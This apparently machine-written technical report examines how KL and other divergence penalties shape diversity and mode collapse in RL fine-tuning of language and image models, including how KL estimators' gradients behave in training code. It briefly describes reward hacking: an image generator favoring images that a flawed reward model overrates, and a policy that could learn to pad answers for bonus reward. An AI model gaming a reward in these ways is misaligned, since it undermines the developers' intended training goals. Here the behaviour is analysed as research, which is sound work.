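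Forward KL keeps more of the reference model's behavior than reverse KL, but in this example the extra probability it preserves is all on the wrong answer. At β = 0.1, the policy's entropy is 0.33 nats under forward KL and 0.12 under reverse KL, so an experimenter who measured diversity by entropy would conclude that forward KL had preserved more of it. The relative probabilities of the correct answers are the same in both cases.

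### Equally rewarded answers keep their odds

The 39-to-1 odds are not peculiar to KL. For a general f-divergence, the marginal gain is r − β · f′(π/π_ref). If f is differentiable and strictly convex, f′ always increases, so only one ratio gives a particular gain:

**π/π_ref = (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β)**

Only the reward on the right-hand side differs between answers, so two answers with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, and the odds between them stay the same as under the reference model. Some penalties, such as chi-squared, can reduce an answer's probability to zero, but then every answer with the same reward also has zero probability.

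The formula comes from Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Reverse KL*. (They first give a version with the normalizing constant outside the inverse function. It works for reverse KL, but for forward KL with positive rewards it would favor the answers with the lowest reward. The version with λ inside is the one to use.)

Total variation is an exception because its generator is made of two straight lines. With β at 0.1, the policies (0, 0.99, 0.01) and (0, 0.39, 0.61) both earn a reward of 1 and have a total variation of 0.6 from the reference. The objective has the same value for both, so changing the odds is allowed but brings no gain.

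Changing the divergence has a limited effect when a checker gives every correct answer the same reward. If the reference model gives one correct solution much higher probability than the others, so does the exact optimum under either direction of KL, Jensen–Shannon or chi-squared, whatever the value of β.

### Forward KL can leave the support

Forward KL does not directly penalize answers that the reference model never gives. Suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. If λ is 2, the first two answers get probabilities of 0.6/(2 − 0) = 0.3 and 0.4/(2 − 1) = 0.4. The remaining 0.3 goes to the third answer, so the best policy is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Reverse KL keeps the third answer at zero because it multiplies that answer's reference probability, which is zero, by e².

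According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the optimum leaves the support only if an answer outside it has a higher reward than every answer inside. The penalty must also be weak enough. In this example, the policy stays inside the support once β exceeds about 1.43.

A language model gives no answer a probability of exactly zero, but the example changes very little if the reference model gives the third answer a probability of one in a million. With β still at 1, the policy gives that answer a probability of about 30% under forward KL and about 0.0004% under reverse KL. With β at 0.1, the probabilities are 93% and about 5%. If the reward of 2 is a reward model's mistake, forward KL offers much less protection than reverse KL.

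Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, nevertheless recommend forward KL for keeping robot policies away from out-of-distribution actions. In practice, their penalty adds an imitation loss on the logged actions, which is easy to compute for a diffusion policy (one that builds an action by removing noise step by step). This loss pulls the policy toward the log and may work well, but it doesn't rule out unseen actions.

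### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a perfectly trained policy would look like. With a reverse KL penalty, the objective can be rewritten exactly as

**expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖target)**

where the target is the reverse KL optimum above. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the left side means minimizing reverse KL to the target. A flexible enough model can match a target with several modes, whatever the direction of the divergence. If the target itself has only one mode, a policy that loses diversity has solved the problem correctly.

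One of the two common ways they find to get such a target is to combine a small β with rewards that differ slightly. When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely under the target. *GARDO* (2025) uses the same formula to explain reward hacking in image generators. If the reference model gives two images equal probability and a flawed reward model scores the worse one higher, the target favors that image.

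The other way is the equal-reward case, in which rare correct answers stay rare. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which answer is more likely depends on β. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1, with log-probabilities under the reference of −4.05 and −5.95 respectively. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policies did switch from the common answer to the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

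*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to prove the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but it uses a weaker criterion. Its proof starts from the same reverse KL optimum and shows that the strict support is preserved, meaning every answer keeps a nonzero probability. Even 10^−434 would qualify, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

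A policy that removes all the wrong answers and keeps the reference model's odds among the correct ones would not meet their definition if those odds are lopsided. If the reference model spreads its probability over many correct solutions, the equal-reward target does too. "Designed to collapse" is a fair description of the objective when β is small and rewards are unequal, but with equal rewards the objective preserves any imbalance in the reference model.

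### Paying more for rare correct answers

If the target is the problem, changing the reward can fix it. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

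In the three-answer example with β at 0.1, the anchor is the second answer. The third is 39 times rarer under the reference model, so it gets a bonus of 0.1 · ln 39, which raises its reward from 1 to about 1.37. Under reverse KL, this bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, and each correct answer gets half the probability. With β at 0.001, a bonus of less than 0.004 has the same effect.

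The bonus is derived from the reverse KL formula, and with an exact forward KL penalty it overshoots. The best policy for the adjusted rewards is then about (0.04, 0.11, 0.85), which makes the rare answer the most likely. The paper also has a second version that leaves the reward at r(z) and substitutes the anchor's reference probability in the penalty. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL, but under forward KL the second gives each correct answer a probability of about 47%.

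In the first test, a 3-billion-parameter model was asked for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded for any valid reply. Across a range of β values and seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and were just as accurate.

In the second test, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model learned from a reward model's scores. The table shows its results on creative questions, and the scores in the second column come from a different reward model. RLOO is another standard policy-gradient method.

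| Training | Reward on test questions | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA raised the reward, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a clear gain on that measure. Neither version improved semantic diversity over GRPO.

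The third test used a model that designs drug molecules. MARA found about 4% more unique high-reward molecules than the standard method at one reward threshold and 11% to 12% more at a stricter one. Broader measures of how much the molecules differed were about the same for both methods.

None of these tests involves long chains of reasoning, where the bonus could cause problems because it depends on the probability of the whole text. At 0.44 nats per token, the average for the reasoning model discussed earlier, a correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens longer would earn about 0.44 extra reward at β = 0.001, so a policy could learn to write needlessly long answers. MARA also can't reward a rare answer until the policy samples it.

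### Collapse on the way to the target

In the random-number test, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favored, but not all did. A target that preserves the starting odds would never favor 2, so something besides the target must have influenced the runs during training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected reward itself. They study a softmax policy that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

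**d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j**

where A is the advantage. The probabilities appear because the policy reinforces an outcome only when it samples it, so common outcomes get more reinforcement.

In the three-answer example, the average reward starts at 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The equation gives 0.39 · 0.6 = 0.234 for the common one and 0.01 · 0.6 = 0.006 for the rare one. Although their rewards are equal, the odds of the common answer over the rare one grow from 39 to 1 to about 460 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%.

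Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, which is a little too strong. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and exact gradient ascent would change nothing. The odds drift only while worse outcomes remain, and the drift slows as they disappear. (Training on samples adds noise, which could still tip the balance, and might explain the runs that settled on 2.)

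A reverse KL penalty also changes the end point of training. With any β above zero, the unique optimum in this example has odds of 39 to 1, so exact training would eventually have to bring the odds back down from 460 to 1. But when β is small, the penalty has only a weak effect, and a policy that almost never samples the rare answer has little opportunity to recover it. An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the problem to the update rule and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

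As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. Their GRPO version uses the outcome's share of the sampled group in place of that probability. If seven of eight samples reach one correct answer and the eighth reaches another, the rewards become 8/7 and 8. With this scaling but no penalty, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, which in the three-answer example is (0, 0.5, 0.5).

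In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The scaled version covered all four, and its distance from the reward-proportional distribution was about a ninth of GRPO's. On a four-dimensional grid, its distance was only about 30% smaller than GRPO's.

Reward-proportional sampling often produces mediocre outcomes when there are many of them. Ten outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would together receive as much probability as one outcome with a reward of 1. The method also requires a way to identify texts that reach the same outcome. If every long text counted as a different outcome, each would have a share of one in eight and the scaling would have no effect.

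### Collapse among strategies

For reasoning problems, the most important loss may be that of whole approaches, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026), a different team from the one behind χPO, define a strategy as a group of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. On solutions to math problems, these groups largely matched the methods a person would recognize.

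Under stated conditions on the learning rate and solution length, GRPO and two related algorithms provably concentrate nearly all their probability on one strategy, with high probability. A further theorem covers training with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. It shows that the optimal policy's probability on the best strategy can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the gap in reward between that strategy and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β.

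Forward KL still lets the policy concentrate on the best strategy, but it takes a larger reward gap. In the formula for the forward KL optimum, λ is above the highest reward, so λ − r is larger than the gap for every other strategy. Each of those strategies therefore has probability less than β · π_ref/gap, and together they have less than β/gap. Suppose the reference model uses the best strategy 1% of the time and β is 0.001. For that strategy to reach 99%, the gap has to be about 0.009 under reverse KL and about 0.1 under forward KL.

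This seems to conflict with the equal-reward result because the theorem assigns one reward to each strategy as a whole, while a checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If the policy can learn to remove the errors within each strategy, the target under a small β keeps the correct solutions in their reference proportions, 53% to 47%. If the policy can only choose between the strategies, then with β at 0.01 a reverse KL penalty puts 99.995% of the probability on the better one, and a forward KL penalty puts about 95% on it. Real training probably falls between these two cases.

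In two model families, accuracy eventually dropped sharply under all five standard training recipes, two of which included a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. Huang and colleagues avoided the drop by prompting the model with several different strategies for each problem and adding a term that balances how fast each strategy improves. This beat strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points on competition math and other benchmarks. The method changes the prompts as well as the objective, so the gain can't be attributed to balancing alone.

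### Fitting the target is a separate choice

A divergence can enter training in two places, the penalty that helps define the target and the loss that then fits the policy to that target. The two don't have to use the same direction.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) shows this most clearly. Its target is the reverse KL optimum, π_b · exp(A/β)/Z. The forward KL from this target to the policy is, apart from a constant,

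**−E_π_b[exp(A/β) · ln π] / Z**

which amounts to AWR's weighted imitation. A reverse KL penalty defines the target, and forward KL does the fitting.

DPO has the same combination. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it from the reward objective with a reverse KL penalty. Now suppose people prefer the first of two answers 80% of the time, and let p be the preference rate that the policy's implied rewards predict. DPO's average loss is

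**−0.8 · ln p − 0.2 · ln(1 − p)**

which is the forward KL from (0.8, 0.2) to (p, 1 − p), plus a constant. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) extends this from pairs to whole policies. It argues that DPO corresponds to forward KL from the optimal policy and ordinary reinforcement learning to reverse KL, and proposes a method, EXO, that fits by reverse KL instead.

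The literature seems contradictory to readers who don't separate the KL direction of the penalty from that of the fit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO's reverse KL, which is the penalty, reduces diversity. A few lines later, it reports that DPO's forward KL, which is used to fit the policy, biases the approximation of the optimal policy.

| Method | Penalty that helps define the target | How the policy is fitted |
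|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty | reverse KL | reverse KL |
| AWR | reverse KL | forward KL |
| DPO | reverse KL | forward KL, on preference rates |
| EXO | reverse KL | reverse KL |
| Reinforcement learning with a forward KL penalty | forward KL | neither direction |

The last row follows from a proof by GX-Chen and colleagues. They show that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the gradient of this objective is not a forward KL gradient for any fixed target. The reward is still an average over the policy's own samples, so adding a forward KL penalty doesn't turn training into a forward KL fit.

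Methods with the same target can still produce different trained policies. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that in a sentiment task, DPO earned more reward for a given KL than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although both had the same objective. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that even DPO's optimum can differ from the reverse KL optimum when an assumption in DPO's derivation fails.

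### The dispute over diffusion models

In 2025, two teams working on image generators reached opposite conclusions about the fit. Both started from the reverse KL optimum.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, minimizes forward KL and therefore averages over what different people like. Their method, DMPO, uses reverse KL instead. (It is unrelated to Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization, which has the same abbreviation.) In a toy problem where the preferred points came from two overlapping clusters in a 60:40 ratio, Diffusion-DPO spread its samples out, while DMPO concentrated them on the larger cluster.

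Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it fits the model by reverse KL. Their method, DAV, searches for images that approximate samples from the target and then trains the model to imitate them, which is a forward KL fit. The search addresses a weakness of methods like AWR, which can only reweight the samples they already have.

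Both teams report better results than their baselines. On one set of prompts, Li and colleagues beat Diffusion-DPO on a learned measure of image quality by 0.47 when they started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, by 0.10 with the larger SDXL, and by 0.02 with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. The margin may have shrunk partly because they used published Diffusion-DPO models in the first two comparisons and trained both methods themselves only in the third. The pattern would also fit the idea that the direction of the divergence matters less for more capable models.

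The two losses differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL divergence. Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred image and the rejected one widens, while the reverse KL loss reaches its minimum at a fixed preference rate, 99% in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs. A forward KL loss with the same 99% target would have its minimum at the same point, but the main comparisons don't include one.

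Lee and colleagues measure diversity by how different the generated images look. DAV scored 8.04 for aesthetic quality and 0.53 for diversity, compared with 6.83 and 0.48 for DDPO, a reinforcement learning baseline. The original model scored 5.40 and 0.65, so the forward KL fit still lost diversity. One likely reason is that DAV builds each round's target from the current model. If every fit were exact, ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with β ten times smaller. Adding a reverse KL penalty toward the original model raised diversity to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score to 6.99.

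DAV uses extra computation to search for good images, and the reinforcement learning baselines don't. Its advantage could therefore come from better samples instead of the forward KL fit. A cleaner test would compare both directions of KL using the same target and samples.

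## Does training code apply the divergence it names?

Training code that names reverse KL sometimes follows the gradient of forward KL, or of no divergence at all. The code has to estimate KL from samples, and a formula that estimates the value of KL well can still have the wrong gradient.

### Three estimates of one number

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible answer. Training code looks only at the tokens the policy has just sampled and compares their probabilities under the two models. Write ρ for the ratio π_ref/π at a sampled token. Three estimates are common:

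- **k1 = −ln ρ**
- **k2 = (ln ρ)²/2**
- **k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ**

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed the second and third as better ways to measure the value of KL.

Reverse KL is by definition the average of k1 over the policy's samples, so k1 is unbiased. It is also noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives a token less probability than the reference does. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even the estimate from a whole set of samples can be negative, although KL never is. k2 is never negative and is usually less noisy, but it is biased.

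k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. Over the policy's samples, ρ averages Σ π · (π_ref/π) = 1, so the addition doesn't change the average. It does keep the estimate from going negative, because ln ρ is never more than ρ − 1.

The table applies all three to the example from the first section, in which three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference and 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001 under the policy.

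| | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Second answer | 4 | −1.39 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Third answer | 100 | −4.61 | 10.6 | 94.4 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.61 | 0.40 | 3.0 |

k3 has a reputation for low variance, but here its standard deviation is five times that of k1, because one sample in a thousand gives 94.4. The reputation holds when the two models are close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that the variance can even be infinite when the tails of the distributions differ enough.

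(The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints k3 with the ratio upside down, as π/π_ref. Averaged over the policy's samples, that version gives chi-squared minus reverse KL.)

### From value to gradient

Training moves the policy's parameters along a gradient, so what matters is the gradient of the penalty. Reverse KL depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy's probabilities appear in the formula and the policy also produces the samples. For an unbiased estimate k, the gradient therefore has two parts:

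**∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇ln π]**

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the sampled tokens as fixed. If the code adds k to the loss, it gets only the first part. The full gradient of reverse KL works out to

**E_π[−ln ρ · ∇ln π]**

and each estimate can be checked against it.

Differentiating k1 removes the reference model and leaves ∇ln π. The average of this gradient is Σ π · (∇π/π) = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so k1 used as a loss adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives −ln ρ · ∇ln π, which on average is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

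k3 takes a few more steps:

1. Since π_ref is fixed, ∇ρ = −ρ · ∇ln π and ∇ln ρ = −∇ln π.
2. Therefore ∇k3 = ∇ρ − ∇ln ρ = (1 − ρ) · ∇ln π.
3. The average over the policy's samples is E_π[∇ln π] − E_π[ρ · ∇ln π], and the first term is zero, as it was for k1.
4. In the second term π cancels, since −Σ π · (π_ref/π) · ∇ln π = −Σ π_ref · ∇ln π.
5. This equals ∇ Σ π_ref · ln(π_ref/π), which is the gradient of **forward KL**.

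The derivation follows Tang and Munos's *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). They use "reverse KL" for KL(π_ref‖π), which this report calls forward KL, so they mean forward KL when they write that k3 minimizes reverse KL. One line of their proof has a stray minus sign, but the result is correct. They call the regularization incidental because all of it comes from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying ρ − 1 by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the gradient λ times that of forward KL.

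The factors −ln ρ and 1 − ρ are, apart from their sign, the pseudo-rewards that Go and colleagues derived for the two directions of KL divergence, with the reference model as the target. k3 therefore corrects tokens that have become too rare much more strongly than k2 does, and corrects those that have become too common more weakly.

With a reward in the objective, the two gradients lead to different policies. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a problem with 100 possible actions, where the policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward KL optimum. In the previous section's example, that optimum was the one that left more probability on the wrong answer.

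### Reward or loss

Code can also subtract β · k from the reward, as PPO usually does for language models. The estimate is then a constant that multiplies ∇ln π, which gives only the second part of the gradient. For k1, this is the whole reverse KL gradient because the first part is zero. Jaques and colleagues used this form for their chatbots.

k3 does not work in the reward, because it is positive for tokens that have become too rare as well as for those that have become too common. In the table above, the third answer is 100 times too rare. With k1 in the reward it earns a bonus of 4.6β, which helps it recover, but with k3 it pays a penalty of 94.4β and becomes rarer still.

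| Estimate | Unbiased for the value of reverse KL? | Can be negative? | Expected gradient, in the loss | Expected gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | yes | yes | zero | reverse KL |
| k2 | no | no | reverse KL | neither direction |
| k3 | yes | no | forward KL | reverse KL minus forward KL |

The last cell means training increases forward KL. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss cancels the forward KL terms and leaves the correct gradient.

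This table treats a whole answer as one action, but most code computes the loss token by token. A token-level loss ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens, much as BRAC's policy regularization ignores the future divergence that its value penalty includes. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for this effect if the code sums the penalty over the rest of the answer.

For k3, working by token also changes which divergence the loss represents. The loss applies forward KL to the next token after text that the policy wrote, whereas forward KL between whole answers averages over text that the reference wrote. If the policy stops opening solutions in a certain way, the token-level loss has no samples with that opening and can't restore what would have followed it. Tang and Munos conclude that the gradient of this loss is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole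 answers.

### How much it matters in practice

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with a KL coefficient β of 0.001. Rewards at a given KL were similar whether they put k3 in the loss or used the correct gradient, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL nearly agree.

The difference was large when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a policy far from the larger model's. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while k3 made little progress. Gradients for whole answers reduced it even faster. Reverse KL is a somewhat unfair measure for k3, whose gradient reduces a different quantity, but people who use k3 usually intend to reduce reverse KL.

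Liu and colleagues ran GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with a strong penalty (β = 0.5). Training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, as the derivation predicts. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference and rewards varied less than with k3.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of placement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, placing k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss, with β between 0.05 and 1. Every update used fresh samples from the current policy.

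- **k1 in the loss** made some of the Qwen runs unstable, and the Llama runs at every β except 0.1.
- **k3 in the reward** caused partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models.
- **k3 in the loss** trained stably.
- **k1 in the reward** also trained stably and gave the best accuracy.

With β at 0.05, Qwen did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6% on two math tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. In a shorter Qwen experiment, k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone, which supports the idea that the gradient matters more than the estimate.

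However, the comparison changes more than the direction of KL. k1 in the reward also accounts for later tokens, which a token-level k3 loss does not. The same β may also restrain the policy more in one case than in the other. Because accuracy fell as β rose, this could explain some of the gap. Shah and colleagues left out k2, which in a token-level loss would have changed only the direction.

The two studies' results on diversity also conflict. Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, consistent with the usual account of reverse KL. But Liu and colleagues measured slightly higher entropy with k2 than with k3, even though k2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as k1 in the reward. The models, penalty strengths and treatment of later tokens all differed, so neither result isolates the effect of KL direction.

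Shah and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles using answers from older copies of the policy, as large training systems often do to save time. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. No configuration has an exactly correct gradient in this setting, so a biased penalty can still be useful.

### What the libraries do now

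GRPO originally put k3 in the loss. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL library, still gives that formula in 2026, but β is zero by default, so default runs have no KL penalty. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives the same default. For published recipes, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, three later variants of GRPO.

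According to the verl library's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, users should turn on the KL loss for GRPO and can select k1, k2, k3 or a full calculation. Adding a plus sign to the name, as in "k3+", keeps the chosen estimate's value but uses k2's gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also describes this combination. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and report that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss.

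DeepSeek, the company that developed GRPO, has since corrected the penalty. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the loss multiplies k3 by w = π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the sample. Before the first update w equals 1, but it still has a gradient, so

**∇(w · k3) = k3 · ∇ln π + (1 − ρ) · ∇ln π = −ln ρ · ∇ln π**

The terms in ρ cancel, which leaves k2's gradient for every sample. DeepSeek says it uses the correction because plain k3 puts enormous weight on tokens that have become much rarer under the policy than under the reference. With β at 0.001, a sampled token that is 10,000 times rarer under the policy has a factor of about −10 under plain k3 and −0.009 after the correction. In the same report, DeepSeek says that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Hugging Face includes a KL bias correction in TRL but leaves it off by default.

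The weight w also corrects for stale samples at the token level. Without it, even k2's gradient is biased once the policy differs from the one that generated the data. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights each form of KL needs in this case.

Other corrections change the estimate itself. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calculates the KL terms exactly for a set of top tokens and samples one token to represent the rest, which gives unbiased values and gradients for both forward and reverse KL. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) bases a loss on k2 that can use old or new samples. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the usual losses for forward and reverse KL are biased and derives a separate loss for each.

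### Reading a "reverse KL" baseline

The older practice continues. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses a penalty labeled reverse KL to keep a model near its teacher. It estimates the penalty with k3 at the sampled tokens and adds it to the loss. It deliberately omits the second part of the gradient to reduce noise, and acknowledges that this changes the objective. By the derivation above, differentiating the penalty this way gives a forward KL gradient at each token.

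A study that compares a new forward KL method with a "reverse KL" baseline built this way may be comparing two forms of forward KL. Similar results wouldn't show that direction is unimportant, and different results could come from the strength of the penalty or the treatment of later tokens. To identify the penalty a baseline used, a paper has to state the estimator, whether it was in the reward or the loss, the value of β, and any correction for stale samples, in addition to the formula for the objective.

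## Which penalties preserved diversity in language model experiments?

Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL have each preserved the most diversity in at least one experiment. The results conflict partly because researchers measure diversity differently and compare penalties that differ in more than direction.

### How researchers measure diversity

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
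|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | different runs of n words in a set of answers | whether differently worded answers mean the same thing |
| Embedding spread | average distance between answers, after a sentence model turns each into a vector | different methods on the same topic, which can get similar vectors |
| Entropy | how evenly the policy spreads its probability | whether the extra options are any good |
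| Number of strategies | distinct methods or correct solutions in a sample | methods that the counting rule doesn't recognize |
| pass@k | problems solved at least once in k attempts | every solution after the first |

Entropy and pass@k are the easiest diversity measures to misread. In the earlier three-answer example, forward KL gave higher entropy only because it left more probability on the wrong answer. Pass@k can rise because a model has become more accurate, and a model that had memorized one correct solution to each problem would have a perfect pass@k with no diversity.

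Measured diversity also depends on which answers are compared. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured diversity both among 16 answers to the same prompt and among answers to 500 different prompts. It used distinct n-grams, embedding spread and how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other.

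"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" compares RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The models had 7 billion parameters and either summarized Reddit posts or followed instructions. RLHF made answers to the same prompt much less diverse. It also reduced diversity across prompts, but by less and only on some measures. However, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained to summarize Reddit posts.

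The RLHF models had a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.05. The results show that this standard setup reduced diversity, but not that the direction of KL was responsible, because the comparison included no other divergence.

### DPO with other divergences

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang and colleagues tested other divergences by generalizing DPO. Their method, f-DPO, rearranges the earlier condition for the best policy, with u = π/π_ref and λ as the marginal gain that all answers share:

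**r = λ + β · f′(u)**

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so λ cancels when both answers have the same prompt. The loss for a pair is

**−ln σ(β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l))**

where u_w belongs to the preferred answer, u_l belongs to the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. For reverse KL, f′(u) is ln u + 1, which gives ordinary DPO.

The derivation needs an f′ that is invertible and undefined at zero. Otherwise the best policy may give some answers zero probability. Each such answer then adds its own unknown term to the equation for r, and those terms don't cancel. Chi-squared and total variation don't meet this condition, but all the divergences in the table below do.

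Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers. To measure diversity, they drew 25 answers per prompt. Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers, so a lower score means more diversity. In the table, α = 1 would be forward KL and α = 0 reverse KL, the opposite of the convention that Kruszewski and colleagues use.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
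|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The model trained with forward KL produced 39% more distinct word pairs than the one trained with reverse KL, but its accuracy was only about four percentage points above chance. It may be diverse mainly because it learned little from preference training, but the table has no results from before that training to compare it with.

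The same β also has very different effects under different divergences. Suppose people prefer one answer 80% of the time and β is 0.1. Fitting that rate under reverse KL requires u_w to be about a million times as large as u_l. Under forward KL, the preferred answer's probability can stay the same while the rejected answer becomes 15 times less likely. A fairer test would compare the divergences at equal accuracy.

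In a second test, on positive film reviews, reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. f-DPO also achieved more reward than PPO for a given divergence. But PPO was unstable when the reward included a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the wide range of those penalties. The printed formula suggests another cause, because it subtracts β · f(u) from the reward of each answer the policy samples. With forward KL's generator, −ln u, this adds β times the reverse KL to the average reward, which encourages the policy to move away from the reference.

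They also studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. They proved that fine-tuning can raise the calibration error by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when KL is below 0.125 nats. In the experiments, calibration got worse as training went on and a larger β limited the decline, which is evidence more about the strength of a penalty than its direction.

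### Replaying the reference model's correct answers

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, applies forward KL or Jensen–Shannon to reasoning problems with an automatic check. It treats easy and hard questions differently:

1. Before training, the reference model answers each question eight times. Questions it gets right at least six times (seven for Qwen models) count as mastered, and the rest as hard.
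2. The reference model answers each mastered question once more. If this answer is correct, the method stores it. Otherwise, the question leaves the mastered set.
3. On hard questions, the policy trains on the reward alone, with no penalty.
4. On mastered questions, it trains only to stay close to the reference model, using the stored answers.

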